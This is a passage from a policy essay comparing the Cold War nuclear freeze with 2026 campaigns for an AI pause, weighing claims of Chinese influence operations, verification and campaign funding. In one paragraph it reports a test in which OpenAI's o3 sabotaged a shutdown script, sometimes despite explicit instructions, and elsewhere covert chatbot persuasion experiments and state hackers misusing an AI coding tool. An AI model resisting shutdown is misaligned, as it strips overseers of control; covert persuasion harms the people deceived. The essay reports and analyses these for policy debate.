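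Six days later Cotton asked the Justice Department to investigate a network of foreign actors "led by the Chinese Communist Party". He used the $2 billion figure without saying that the money came from European donors (Office of Senator Cotton). In July Representative Gooden also wrote to the department, citing Lyman's second report and the news of the grand jury (Office of Representative Gooden, 2026). All three letters relied on the same researcher, though a reader who saw them together might think that several investigations had reached the same conclusion.

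Lyman was more careful when he testified to a House Foreign Affairs subcommittee on 15 September. According to IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* (2026), he said China had launched "complex bot networks" against American AI and repeated the $23.6 billion figure, but warned against treating every opponent of data centres as part of a foreign campaign. Another witness, Matthew Johnson of the Jamestown Foundation, said Beijing "cannot simply command" American activists or institutions and has to cultivate relationships with them. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Sydney Kamlager-Dove, agreed that foreign influence deserved scrutiny but also wanted Congress to look at Trump's foreign business dealings and his handling of chip exports.

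Members of the administration claimed more than the witnesses did. Trump said of the opposition that "a big part of it is China". His interior secretary, Doug Burgum, told an industry audience that it was "not organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money". The Heritage Foundation, which had attacked the nuclear freeze while accepting that its roots were American, again published a more measured view. Owen (2026) wrote in *Is China Working Against U.S. Data Centers?* that Beijing's propaganda "won't derail" American AI but could make progress more costly, which is close to the careful realist's position of 1982.

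### The accused and the polls

In Utah, the investor Kevin O'Leary faced strong opposition to a planned data-centre project about twice the size of Manhattan. He announced that his staff had found two Chinese "cells", the non-profit Alliance for a Better Utah and the political consultancy Elevate Strategies. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026) reports that the non-profit's revenue was about $200,000 in 2024, similar to earlier years, though O'Leary had spoken of millions. Gabi Finlayson, a partner at the consultancy, said that nobody paid it to make content, "let alone any foreign government". On 25 June O'Leary admitted that he had "no evidence" of Chinese funding for any of those he had named, and most of them sued him for defamation.

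Other opponents gave similar answers. Elena Schlossberg, an activist in Virginia, said she knew the opposition was organic because people across the country kept asking her for help. Tim Donaghy of Greenpeace USA said companies always blame "outside agitators" when they want to avoid criticism. Activists have an interest in saying this, and they cannot know who pays every other group. But Linvill's centre looked for a coordinated Chinese effort, and he told NPR, "We haven't found much." He could not rule out secret payments to influencers, though he saw no need for them when so many real people were already angry.

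*China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) cites a WIRED report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos presenting China as a technological threat.

Most polls show opposition far too large for a few fake accounts to explain. In a Gallup survey in March 2026, 71 percent of Americans said they would oppose a data centre in their area, and 48 percent of all respondents said they would strongly oppose it. Results vary with the question and the date, and a Harvard and MIT poll found only 32 percent opposed and 40 percent in favour. But opposition was growing. A University of Pennsylvania survey put it at 61 percent in early August, up 12 points since February and March.

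Twelve percent of roughly 270 million American adults is about 32 million people. For X's 200 accounts to have caused even a tenth of that rise, each would have needed to persuade about 16,000 people. The timing also counts against a large effect. Local opponents had already blocked or delayed $64 billion of projects by mid-2025, several months before the winter when OpenAI's operators were active.

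On the ladder of claims, most of the accusations assert more than their evidence supports.

| Accusation | What it asserts | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on its banned accounts | An attempt, with amplification | The same, probably by a contractor in the data-centre case |
| X on its 200 accounts | Amplification | The same, by accounts X suspects are Chinese |
| Lyman on state media | Amplification | The same, done openly |
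| Lyman on Singham | Payment by the Chinese state | Payment by Singham |
| Bitcoin Policy Institute on the PSL | Steering and changed outcomes | The party led one large campaign, with no evidence of Chinese direction |
| American Energy Institute on donors | Opposition that foreigners fuel | European payments to groups with many causes |
| Cotton on a network "led by" Beijing | Control | No more than Lyman's evidence |
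| Trump on China's "big part" | A changed outcome | No published evidence |
| O'Leary on Utah | Payment | Nothing, by his own later admission |

### Power bills and extinction

Neither OpenAI nor X reported any posts about the risk of human extinction, or any calls for an AI pause. The closest allegation is from Lyman, who claimed that an influence campaign culminated in a panel Sanders held on AI's "existential threat", where two of the speakers were Chinese scholars. He did not show that anyone in China had arranged the panel.

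Evidence about data centres does not automatically apply to pause campaigns. The two causes overlap, because a moratorium on data centres would slow AI development whatever voters' reasons for wanting it. But electricity bills are a more convenient subject for a Chinese influence operation. Americans were already complaining about them, and those complaints have no bearing on what China builds at home, whereas a warning that advanced AI could kill everyone applies to Chinese AI too.

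### How much covert persuasion can do

Researchers can now run experiments to measure the effect of hidden messages, which Cold War officials could only guess at. The most relevant experiment found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. The first used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used the ordinary chatbot and then had a single conversation with one that openly tried to persuade them.

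Eight weeks of covert argument by a chatbot moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a question with two possible answers. The one openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points. The researchers concluded that earlier experiments had probably overstated the danger to democracies, because they mostly assigned people to openly persuasive conversations, which a chatbot cannot force its users to have.

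Even the larger effect may not last. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, found that openly persuasive AI shifted opinions by 12.9 points straight after a conversation, but by only 1.9 points when they contacted the same people again in September. If the 21-point shift faded by the same proportion, about three points would remain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI's persuasiveness in studies has not shown up in real politics.

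Unlike the Chinese operations, the chatbot in the eight-week experiment argued only when the subject arose, so some participants may have heard little of its case. It also spoke to each person alone, whereas fake accounts try to make an opinion look popular, and people may respond differently to an apparent crowd. The University of Zurich's experiment with undisclosed AI accounts on a Reddit debating forum is a closer comparison, and *How Far Did They Go?* (2026) examines its tactics. But the researchers stopped that experiment early, and people on the forum had invited strangers to change their minds.

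Velez and his colleagues also had their chatbot argue against what people already believed, while the operators OpenAI caught were repeating a complaint that many Americans shared. Someone who already agrees with a message may still sign a petition or go to a meeting because of it. A fake account that persuaded nobody could tell a few dozen angry residents when their county council would vote, and an opinion survey would not detect the effect.

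## How far the Cold War case fits an AI pause

The Chinese operators caught in 2026 wrote mostly about power bills, so their posts are little evidence of how Beijing would respond to a campaign for an AI pause. People on both sides of that question have looked to the Cold War instead and drawn opposite lessons.

### The freeze as a model and as a warning

Lovely calls the companies' effort to replace people with machines the "Obsoleting Project" and thinks the nuclear freeze campaign shows how to stop it. He credits the campaign's success to its simple demand that both superpowers freeze their arsenals, which attracted retired admirals and budget hawks as well as pacifists and labour unions. Reagan's officials helped the campaign unintentionally. One said the country could fully recover from an all-out nuclear war in two to four years, and that everyone would survive if there were enough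 shovels.

Rothman calls the people who want to freeze AI its "most dogmatic opponents" and applies Krauthammer's criticism of the nuclear freeze to them. Krauthammer's main objection was that a halt would remove the leverage the West needed to get arms reductions. This objection fits AI less well, because pause campaigners mainly want the halt itself and would have little left to bargain for if China agreed to one. It fits much better if American voters impose a pause before China has agreed to anything.

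Dodge and Hochberg make the fullest realist case. Dodge works at Gray's old think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy, and Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They argue that China favours AI arms control because it is behind in advanced models and the hardware to run them, so it gains if everyone else slows down, and because it intends to cheat. American law would hold American companies to a treaty, they argue, while the Communist Party would make sure that nobody in China obeyed it. They compare this with German violations of the Versailles Treaty and Soviet violations of nuclear agreements. They want the United States to build as fast as it can and to deny China advanced chips, chipmaking tools, cloud computing and skilled people.

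### The Capitol panel

On 29 April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public discussion at the Capitol on whether AI threatens human survival. This was the panel Lyman linked to an influence campaign. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, spoke in person. Two Chinese speakers joined remotely. Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University, chairs China's national expert committee on AI governance. Zeng Yi, who runs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, is a member.

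The full transcript is in Pekingnology's *Bernie Sanders invited two Chinese AI researchers to talk safety cooperation*. Tegmark thought completely unregulated development carried well over a 20 percent risk of ending civilisation, and Krueger put the risk above 50 percent if nobody acted. Zeng agreed that building superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms people at everything, would be dangerous because nobody has a scientific method for keeping it safe. But he was more hopeful than Krueger about the long run and said he was not against powerful AI.

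Xue said international efforts had been fragmented, and blamed uncertainty about the risks, the speed of the technology and geopolitical rivalry. He called the idea of a race between the United States and China inaccurate. He proposed "safe zones" in which researchers from both countries would work on safety standards and protocols, and wanted the two governments to help poorer countries gain access to AI.

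Some of this suits Beijing, because Americans might see less need for controls on chip exports if they stopped thinking of themselves as being in a race. But neither Chinese speaker asked the United States to stop alone, and neither mentioned those controls. Xue's institute, Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance, later published its own account, *US and Chinese Scholars Warn of Existential AI Risks on Capitol Hill* (2026). It presented the evening as a joint warning and left out Zeng's disagreement with Krueger, but the institute put its own name on it.

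Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had criticised Sanders before the event for asking foreigners to tell Americans what their AI rules should be, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Sanders urges cooperation with China to avert AI apocalypse*. He argued that the real danger was any country other than the United States setting the rules for the world. Sanders replied that if Trump could sit down with Xi Jinping, leading American and Chinese scientists could sit down together too, according to Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026).

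This was open contact rather than covert influence. Sanders issued the invitations himself and told the audience about both men's positions on the Chinese government's committee, so listeners could allow for their loyalties. At the 1981 Georgetown conference, by contrast, Kapralov appeared as a diplomat, and readers learned from Barron that he worked for the KGB. Velikhov's officially sponsored committee of Soviet scientists is the better Cold War comparison.

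Bessent's own position soon changed. In September he proposed an AI dialogue with China, and by November he expected the two governments to share best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He had come to accept that Americans could usefully discuss AI safety with Chinese experts, though his proposal differed from what he had condemned because a treasury secretary, unlike a panel of professors, can negotiate on his country's behalf.

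### Who is ahead

The two cases differ on most of the points that decide whether an appeal for restraint helps a rival.

| Question | Nuclear missiles in the early 1980s | AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who was ahead? | The Soviet Union in missiles based in Europe; experts disputed the overall balance | The United States |
| Who could press the rival's leaders? | Small, persecuted groups and a few scientists | Expert advisers with official posts |
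| Could outsiders check compliance? | Largely, for missiles and nuclear tests | Perhaps for large data centres; hardly at all for what a model is used for |
| Could building alone cause the catastrophe? | No, someone had to fire the weapons | Yes, if developers can lose control of a system |
| Where did people locate the danger? | In what governments might do with the weapons | In the rival, the technology or both |

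A halt in the early 1980s would have preserved the Soviet lead in missiles based in Europe, whereas in AI the United States is ahead. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, published in November 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres had only about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This compares two sites, not two countries, but Epoch also noted that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia and that Huawei's best chips are less energy-efficient. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the US treasury secretary describes China's effort to build its own chips as "probably many years behind".

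A halt that both countries kept would therefore preserve an American lead. China is behind, so it has a reason to want the United States to stop, but much less reason to want a halt that also binds China. This is a problem for Dodge and Hochberg, whose argument depends mostly on the claim that China would cheat.

The one exception is that a country falling further behind may prefer a fixed gap to a growing one. If that is China's position, the closest Cold War parallel is the World Peace Council's Stockholm Appeal, which also came from the side that was behind.

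If the United States paused alone, China could use the time to catch up, though it might do so more slowly than realists expect, because Chinese developers learn from American models. Dodge and Hochberg themselves say that the Chinese company DeepSeek almost certainly trained its R1 model on the outputs of Western models. If American companies stopped releasing better models, their Chinese competitors would have less to copy.

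The American lead may also shrink without a pause. Dodge and Hochberg cite estimates that Western control over key inputs to AI has a half-life of five to ten years. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the most advanced chips Washington lets them buy, while China tries to build its own supply. The United States could therefore probably get better terms for a mutual halt now than in ten years. Dodge and Hochberg would rather use those years to extend the lead, because they do not expect China to keep any agreement.

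### Pressure on Chinese leaders

Bukovsky's complaint that the Soviet people could not pressure their government applies to China too. Chinese leaders face no free elections, whereas American politicians are hearing concerns about AI from several sources. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, has called it one of the most dangerous technologies in history, and the Republican senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn have introduced legislation to restrict its use in fields such as medicine and banking. An appeal for a pause will influence American politics long before it influences Chinese politics, if it ever does.

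Expert advice is a more promising channel. Zeng told the panel that he, Xue and Tegmark had all joined a statement calling for a stop to superintelligence. Andrew Yao, a Chinese computer scientist who won the Turing Award, has warned that sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people. Experts like Xue, Zeng and Yao could play the part in China that Velikhov and Sagdeev played in the Soviet Union. But Velikhov's American contacts did not know at first how close he was to Gorbachev, and his advice mattered only once Gorbachev was in power. Outsiders can't easily tell how much Xi listens to Xue and Zeng.

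Chinese leaders may also fear AI for reasons of their own. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, writes that China considers AI's dangers to the regime and the party as well as to international security. Tegmark made a similar argument at the Capitol. He thought Washington and Beijing needed only to recognise that neither wants a machine to overthrow it, not to trust each other. This motive doesn't depend on public pressure, so Chinese leaders can have it without facing elections. But a party worried about its own rule might be content to control what chatbots tell people, without limiting how capable they become.

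### Whether anyone could check

Dodge and Hochberg argue that AI is unsuited to arms control because inspectors cannot count it. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign without any change an inspector could see. They disclose that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, largely wrote this part of their essay, though this does not affect whether the argument is right.

The argument that inspectors could not police how a model is used is a strong one against a treaty that would allow some uses and forbid others. A pause would instead restrict the training of more capable models, and the most advanced training uses very large numbers of chips. Dodge and Hochberg say that inspectors could not police computing power either, but their policy of denying chips to China requires American officials to know where the chips go.

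They admit that officials often don't. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that allegedly contained restricted Nvidia chips. Reuters found at least 11 Chinese entities trying to use restricted chips through cloud services instead of importing them. If Washington can fix these leaks, some of the same tracking would help it check a pause, but if it can't, the policy of denial will fail too. Tracking exports would not reveal chips that China makes for itself, however. The United States would need inspectors in China or good intelligence to find those.

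A cheat's gain depends partly on how much computing power it can hide. If a training run takes three months on Colossus 2, a secret site with 7 percent of that capacity would need about 43 months (3 ÷ 0.07). The other side would have a long time to notice, which in Jervis's theory makes it safer to hold back first.

The estimate favors the inspectors, because China could link several hidden sites or start from a model it already had. Researchers also keep finding ways to train models with less computing power. DeepSeek reportedly trained R1 for under $6 million. The INF Treaty's negotiators could define missiles by range once, but negotiators of an AI pause would have to keep lowering the limit on computing power.

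### The rival or the technology

If the Soviet Union had secretly built extra missiles during a freeze, it would have gained a military advantage, but the missiles would have killed nobody unless someone fired them. Many supporters of an AI pause think that building an advanced AI system could itself cause a catastrophe. Tegmark told the panel that the first country to reach superintelligence will merely be the first to lose control of it.

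If he is right, one unrestrained developer anywhere is enough to cause a catastrophe for everyone, as in the payoff model's case where any race ends in one. A pause would have to include China to do much good, but an American victory in the race would be no better than a Chinese one.

Dodge and Hochberg themselves cite some evidence for the danger. In a May 2025 test, Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, set up a script to shut down OpenAI's o3 model, and the model sabotaged the script in 79 of 100 runs. When explicitly told to allow the shutdown, it still prevented it in seven. The setting was contrived, and the results fall far short of showing that a future system would escape human control. But Dodge and Hochberg conclude from them that controlling the spread of such capability is very important, and then urge the United States to develop it as quickly as possible. Their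 policy might prevent a Chinese lead, but it would not stop an American company from losing control of its own system.

In the 1980s, both sides of the nuclear debate agreed about what the weapons would do to a city and argued mainly about how governments would behave. The two sides of the AI debate also disagree about the technology. Bessent describes an American lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. He has good reason to worry about Chinese hackers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Anthropic's coding tool to carry out 80 to 90 percent of an espionage campaign against about 30 targets, and had penetrated roughly four of them. But the hackers used an American model, so America's lead did not protect those targets.

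The best-known recent warnings about the technology itself also came from Americans and their competitors in London, not from Beijing. The historian Ferguson (2026) recounts in *AIpocalypse Now* how Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September for AI companies to slow down. He also wanted to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind quickly voiced support. Amodei's head of alignment science, Evan Hubinger, put the chance that AI will kill everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. This doesn't prove that they are right, but it does mean that American voters would be hearing the same warning even if China had never mentioned AI safety.

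### China's proposals and its own rules

Dodge and Hochberg's charge of bad faith concerns what China intends, not just who would gain. Their main evidence is a speech in Shanghai on 26 July 2025, in which Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. They list the plan's main elements as international cooperation, technology sharing and governance frameworks, and see it as an attempt to write the rules and speed up the flow of technology to China and its allies.

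Nothing on their list would halt or limit AI development, so the plan is poor evidence that China wants to persuade the United States to pause, though sharing technology would help a country that is behind. Beijing also doesn't appear to be preparing a pause of its own. Lonergan notes that China's latest five-year plan calls on the country to "seize the commanding heights" of science and technology.

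China has also regulated its own companies. Xue told the panel that the government began with general principles and then passed laws on personal information, data security and cybersecurity. When large language models appeared, it added interim measures for generative AI services. Some Chinese companies have signed voluntary safety commitments. Zeng added that ten ministries had recently issued rules on chatbots that imitate people, partly to keep children from forming close attachments to them.

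These rules are evidence against the idea that Beijing wants regulation only for foreigners, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a pause. They cover data, content and services, and neither Xue nor Zeng described any limit on how capable a Chinese model may become. Xue said the government avoids heavy punishment unless something clearly endangers the public interest, and he praised the system for supporting China's progress in AI.

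### The Trump–Xi talks

Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November 2026, and expected to meet again in December, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The most important AI measure to come out of these meetings was an American proposal, though one would expect Beijing to have pushed for it if China were using talk of safety to slow the United States down. On 20 September, Bessent suggested to Chinese officials in New York that each country alert the other to serious AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks excluded controls on chip exports and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it would accept the proposal.

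China's commerce ministry soon announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue under their regular trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed to the alert channel and to a continuing "Super Intelligence Dialogue", named after the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

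In Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for more coordination against AI's safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control (Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026)). Bessent said the next day that the leaders had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, but Xinhua's report did not mention a military agreement. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

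Lonergan argues that the September agreements are not arms control. They do not restrain either country's AI development, change the balance between the two, or provide for verification or enforcement. She compares them to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. Two months later, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

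Agreements that require so little of China cannot show whether it is acting in good faith. A government that sincerely feared AI would sign them, and so would one that hoped to lull its rival. A promise that required a real sacrifice and that others could check would be far more informative. Gorbachev made one when he stopped nuclear tests and let American seismologists put instruments near his main test site. Xi has not publicly offered anything similar on AI, but Washington has not publicly asked him to. Krueger complained in April that the American government had never seriously proposed to China that they stop together. In September Trump said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

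### Exploiting fear of the rival

People can also exploit fear of a rival. According to Lovely, Reagan discovered in the 1976 primaries that warning of coming Soviet nuclear supremacy won votes. Lovely calls those fears unfounded, which goes too far, since experts disagreed about how to measure the nuclear balance. But Reagan had an electoral reason to choose the most alarming measure, whether or not it was accurate.

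AI companies have a commercial reason to do the same. Sanders suggested to Tegmark that they resist laws protecting children from chatbots by warning that the United States would lose the AI race. Tegmark replied that anyone who believed that warning should talk to the mother of a boy who had killed himself after a chatbot encouraged him to "come home" to it. Rules about how chatbots talk to children need not slow research on more capable models, and China has issued such rules itself. Krueger said the two replies he heard most often when he argued for slowing down were "what about China?" and that nobody can stop AI anyway.

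A threat can be real even when the people warning about it have a motive to exaggerate. Fallout was harmful despite the Soviet propaganda about it. China is a serious competitor, and its hackers did attack American targets. Likewise, Amodei and Altman may be right about the danger of AI even if they have self-interested motives for warning about it. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI adviser, accused them of wanting to form a cartel and police their competitors under the cover of safety. He also pointed out that their companies could face enormous liability if their models enabled a major cyberattack.

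Voters can do better by testing the particular claim. Two days after the Capitol panel, Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, published an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, *America's AI doomers are doing Beijing's work* (2026). He wanted Congress to override state restrictions and speed up construction, and said that data centre opponents' talking points were indistinguishable from those of Chinese state media. That resemblance is not evidence about whether the opponents are right.

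Leamer's better argument was that a moratorium "does not pause AI. It pauses American AI." This is a fair objection to any pause that leaves China out. But he also claimed that Inner Mongolia would absorb every megawatt that Americans failed to bring online. China already has abundant energy. Inner Mongolia, where Huawei built the Horinger site that Epoch studied, is mainly short of good chips. Cancelling a data centre in Virginia would not give Huawei more chips unless Washington also allowed Nvidia to sell them to China.

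## What pause campaigns can do about exploitation

Leamer objects that a moratorium would stop only American AI, which is a fair objection to some of the demands campaigners made in 2026 but not to others. The campaigners all used words like "pause" and "freeze", but they disagreed about who should stop and for how long, and some proposed no way to check that anyone had stopped.

### The demands

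The campaign group PauseAI (2024) urged the United States to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, because nearly all the leading companies were American. But it did not expect any country to give up a competitive advantage for long while others carried on, so it also called for a global pause under a treaty that every UN member would sign. PauseAI (2025) replaced the reference to GPT-4 with "the most powerful general AI systems". In a 2026 appeal for funds, PauseAI described its demand as a pause "ultimately anchored in a binding international treaty".

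The "Freeze AI Now" walkout of 20 October had a narrower aim, which Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described as a "national freeze". *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), an invitation to a workshop at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, added that the pause should last until there was a plan for safety, public oversight and shared benefits. The walkout's organiser, Irreplaceable, was founded by climate activists, civil rights leaders and national unions, and held rallies across 50 American cities and campuses. About two dozen people came to the one outside OpenAI's San Francisco office, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). Irreplaceable tells supporters that after the 1982 march "Washington and Moscow stepped back from the brink". But Forsberg had asked both governments to stop, while a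 national freeze would apply only to the United States.

The data centre moratorium that Sanders introduced in March would also bind only the United States. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) would stop companies from building or upgrading AI data centres, but they could go on training models in existing ones. The halt would last until Congress had passed a long list of laws on AI safety, workers and the environment. The bill would also ban exports of hardware for large-scale AI to any country without comparable laws, starting the day it became law and with no end date. Read literally, this would probably cut off Britain and Japan as well as China, because the list includes union jobs and a local veto over new data centres.

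The bill's findings cite Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei as supporters of a slowdown. Both men supported one only if other countries joined, but the bill's moratorium would start regardless of what other countries did.

In September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a broader bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency had written safety rules. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, according to *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026). The bill would also commit the United States to seeking international agreements, according to the sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, but the American pause would not depend on reaching them.

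Company leaders have mostly asked for less than a pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed that outside evaluators work inside every leading company, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the rate of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He wrote that this did not mean "halting model training". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Irreplaceable still quotes his September essay in support of a freeze.

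| Demand | Whom it would bind | What would start and end it | How anyone would check |
|---|---|---|---|
| PauseAI's proposal | The United States first, then every UN member | Starts at once; ends when developers can build such systems safely and under democratic control | Chip tracking, energy monitoring, whistleblowers, inspections of data centres and chip factories |
| Freeze AI Now walkout | The United States | Starts at once; ends with a plan for safety, oversight and shared benefits | No method in the demand as reported |
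| Data centre moratorium | The United States, with an export ban on countries without comparable laws | Starts when the bill becomes law; the construction halt ends when Congress passes the listed laws and lifts it, but the export ban stays | Subpoenas, inspections and quarterly public reports |
| Sanders–Casar bill | The United States, with diplomacy and export controls abroad | Starts when the bill becomes law; the pause ends when the new agency has rules, but the ban stays | Monitoring by the new agency |
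| Amodei's plan | Anthropic, then companies in democracies, then other countries if possible | Evaluators start now; later steps need agreement | Evaluators inside the companies |

### Reciprocal wording

A campaign can avoid calling for one-sided restraint by asking both countries to stop. Beijing could still repeat the message, but it would be publicising a demand that China stop too. The demand can be short enough for a placard. Team Human's *#TeamHuman*, a statement popular online creators are promoting, asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". According to Semafor, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, also wants the United States and China to pause together.

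Making an American pause conditional on China's agreement to stop would slow it down. Chinese leaders could prevent the pause by doing nothing, and American companies could cite China's silence as a reason to continue. Campaigns need to word the end of the pause just as carefully. WeMove Europe's *AI should serve us, not tech billionaires!* (2026) asks the European Union to work towards a temporary pause "until a global treaty is drafted", but governments can take years to bring a drafted treaty into force, so the pause could end before the treaty takes effect.

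The Dutch cabinet made a better conditional promise in 1984, when it tied its decision on cruise missiles to the number of SS-20s on a date it announced in advance. An AI version might commit the United States to pause on a fixed date if China had by then admitted inspectors to its largest data centres, and to resume if China expelled them. Such a condition is harder to turn into a slogan, but both governments would know what they have to do and by when.

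### The case for stopping first

Some campaigners think the United States should pause first. If almost all the leading companies are American, an American pause would stop most of the riskiest work immediately. It would also make it easier to ask China to stop and leave Chinese developers with fewer new American models to learn from. Gorbachev's unilateral halt to nuclear tests is the most encouraging precedent, because the House of Representatives voted a year later to match it.

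A realist would reply that Gorbachev's halt influenced an elected chamber, which China does not have. Beijing would also have less reason to bargain for something it had already received. The Internet Governance Project (2026), which opposes a pause, argues that every government would have a strong incentive to defect and that nobody could force a powerful state to comply.

A time limit would reduce the risk. Suppose the American lead is nine months and the United States pauses development for six. If Chinese developers keep up their usual pace, the lead falls to three months. If they progress only half as fast without new American models to copy, the lead falls only to six. But a pause can be hard to end once the public is used to it. If this one lasted a year and China kept up its usual pace, China would end up three months ahead.

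Amodei thinks spending an extra year or two learning to make AI safe could greatly reduce the danger. If he is right, a one-sided pause short enough to protect the American lead may be too short to do much good. This is a strong argument for making any long pause reciprocal. The case against a one-sided pause is weaker if a catastrophe seems close, because the lead would then be worth little.

The United States can also take steps alone that leave its lead almost intact. Anthropic has begun admitting outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. In July, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government for the means to slow AI if that became necessary (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). Building those means would not reduce the US lead.

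### Verification

Inspection makes it harder for a rival to agree in public and cheat in secret. Amodo, in *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, argues that inspection would let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. The preamble to *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, makes the treaty's stability depend on checking every party.

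Supporters admit this will be difficult. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a speaker who worked on a treaty proposal with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute acknowledges that inspectors may struggle to tell dangerous AI work from harmless work, and that some methods may not be feasible. The Internet Governance Project raises a more political objection. Its researchers once promoted an international body to identify who was behind cyberattacks, and found that designing it was easier than getting rival states to commit to it.

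The difficulty also depends on where a treaty sets its limit. PauseAI's 2024 proposal covered any model whose training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Suppose that each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second and draws 1.4 kilowatts including cooling, which is roughly right for Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. A 20-megawatt site, the size the moratorium bill uses in one of its definitions of an AI data centre, could run about 14,000 of them. Together they would reach PauseAI's limit in about three weeks:

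10²⁵ ÷ (14,000 × 4 × 10¹⁴) ≈ 1.8 million seconds, or 21 days

Inspectors enforcing that limit would have to find fairly small sites quickly. A higher limit would require them to watch only the very largest sites, but it would also permit more capable models. A campaign that demands verification should therefore say what it wants inspectors to look for.

Insisting on verification could also delay a pause for years, and a government that wanted no pause could keep the technical talks going indefinitely. This is a good reason to develop verification tools now. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. This preparation would not commit either country to a pause.

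### Money

If a campaign names its donors, foreign states will find it harder to fund it secretly, and critics can more easily check rumours about its funding. It should also say who drafted its petitions, since the complaint about the Mississippi Peace Cruise concerned authorship rather than money. Disclosure has limits in a coalition because each member has its own donors. Irreplaceable lists 18 partner groups for the walkout, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and National Nurses United.

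Publishing names can also scare off donors who fear harassment, and it gives opponents material for attacks, as the American Energy Institute's use of European gifts showed. A campaign can limit such misuse by publishing what each large gift was for.

A rule against taking money from the Chinese state is harder to apply than to announce, because the money can come through intermediaries. East German intelligence paid Generals for Peace through a research institute, which presented the money as a donation. A useful rule would therefore also exclude any intermediary that will not say where its money came from. A campaign would still have to decide about a donor like Singham, a private citizen closely aligned with Beijing's positions. Refusing such gifts is safest, because even one would discredit the campaign with the voters it most needs to persuade.

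This costs a rich organisation very little, but few pause groups are rich. PauseAI said in its appeal that its money would run out in October 2026. Gates (2026) writes in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that grassroots groups have received much less money than other parts of the AI safety field and need more within weeks. A group that short of money is more likely to accept a donation without asking where it came from. American donors who worry about Chinese influence on pause campaigns could reduce the risk by funding the campaigns themselves.

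### Chinese developers and Chinese experts

A campaign that criticises only American companies gives Beijing a message it can repeat unchanged. Campaigns can avoid this by holding DeepSeek and Huawei to the same standard as OpenAI and Anthropic. They can still criticise American companies more often, because the most capable models are American and so are the politicians the campaigners can vote out. But a campaign that objects when American firms release models without outside tests should also object when a Chinese firm does so.

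Equal criticism may lose the campaign some Chinese support, since experts who advise the government can hardly sign a statement attacking it. They could more easily endorse a common standard that names no companies. Equal criticism may also annoy American partners who joined because of power bills or jobs and have no interest in China. The West German consensus rule showed the risk of letting any partner veto a demand. A coalition could avoid this risk by settling its position on China before inviting others to join.

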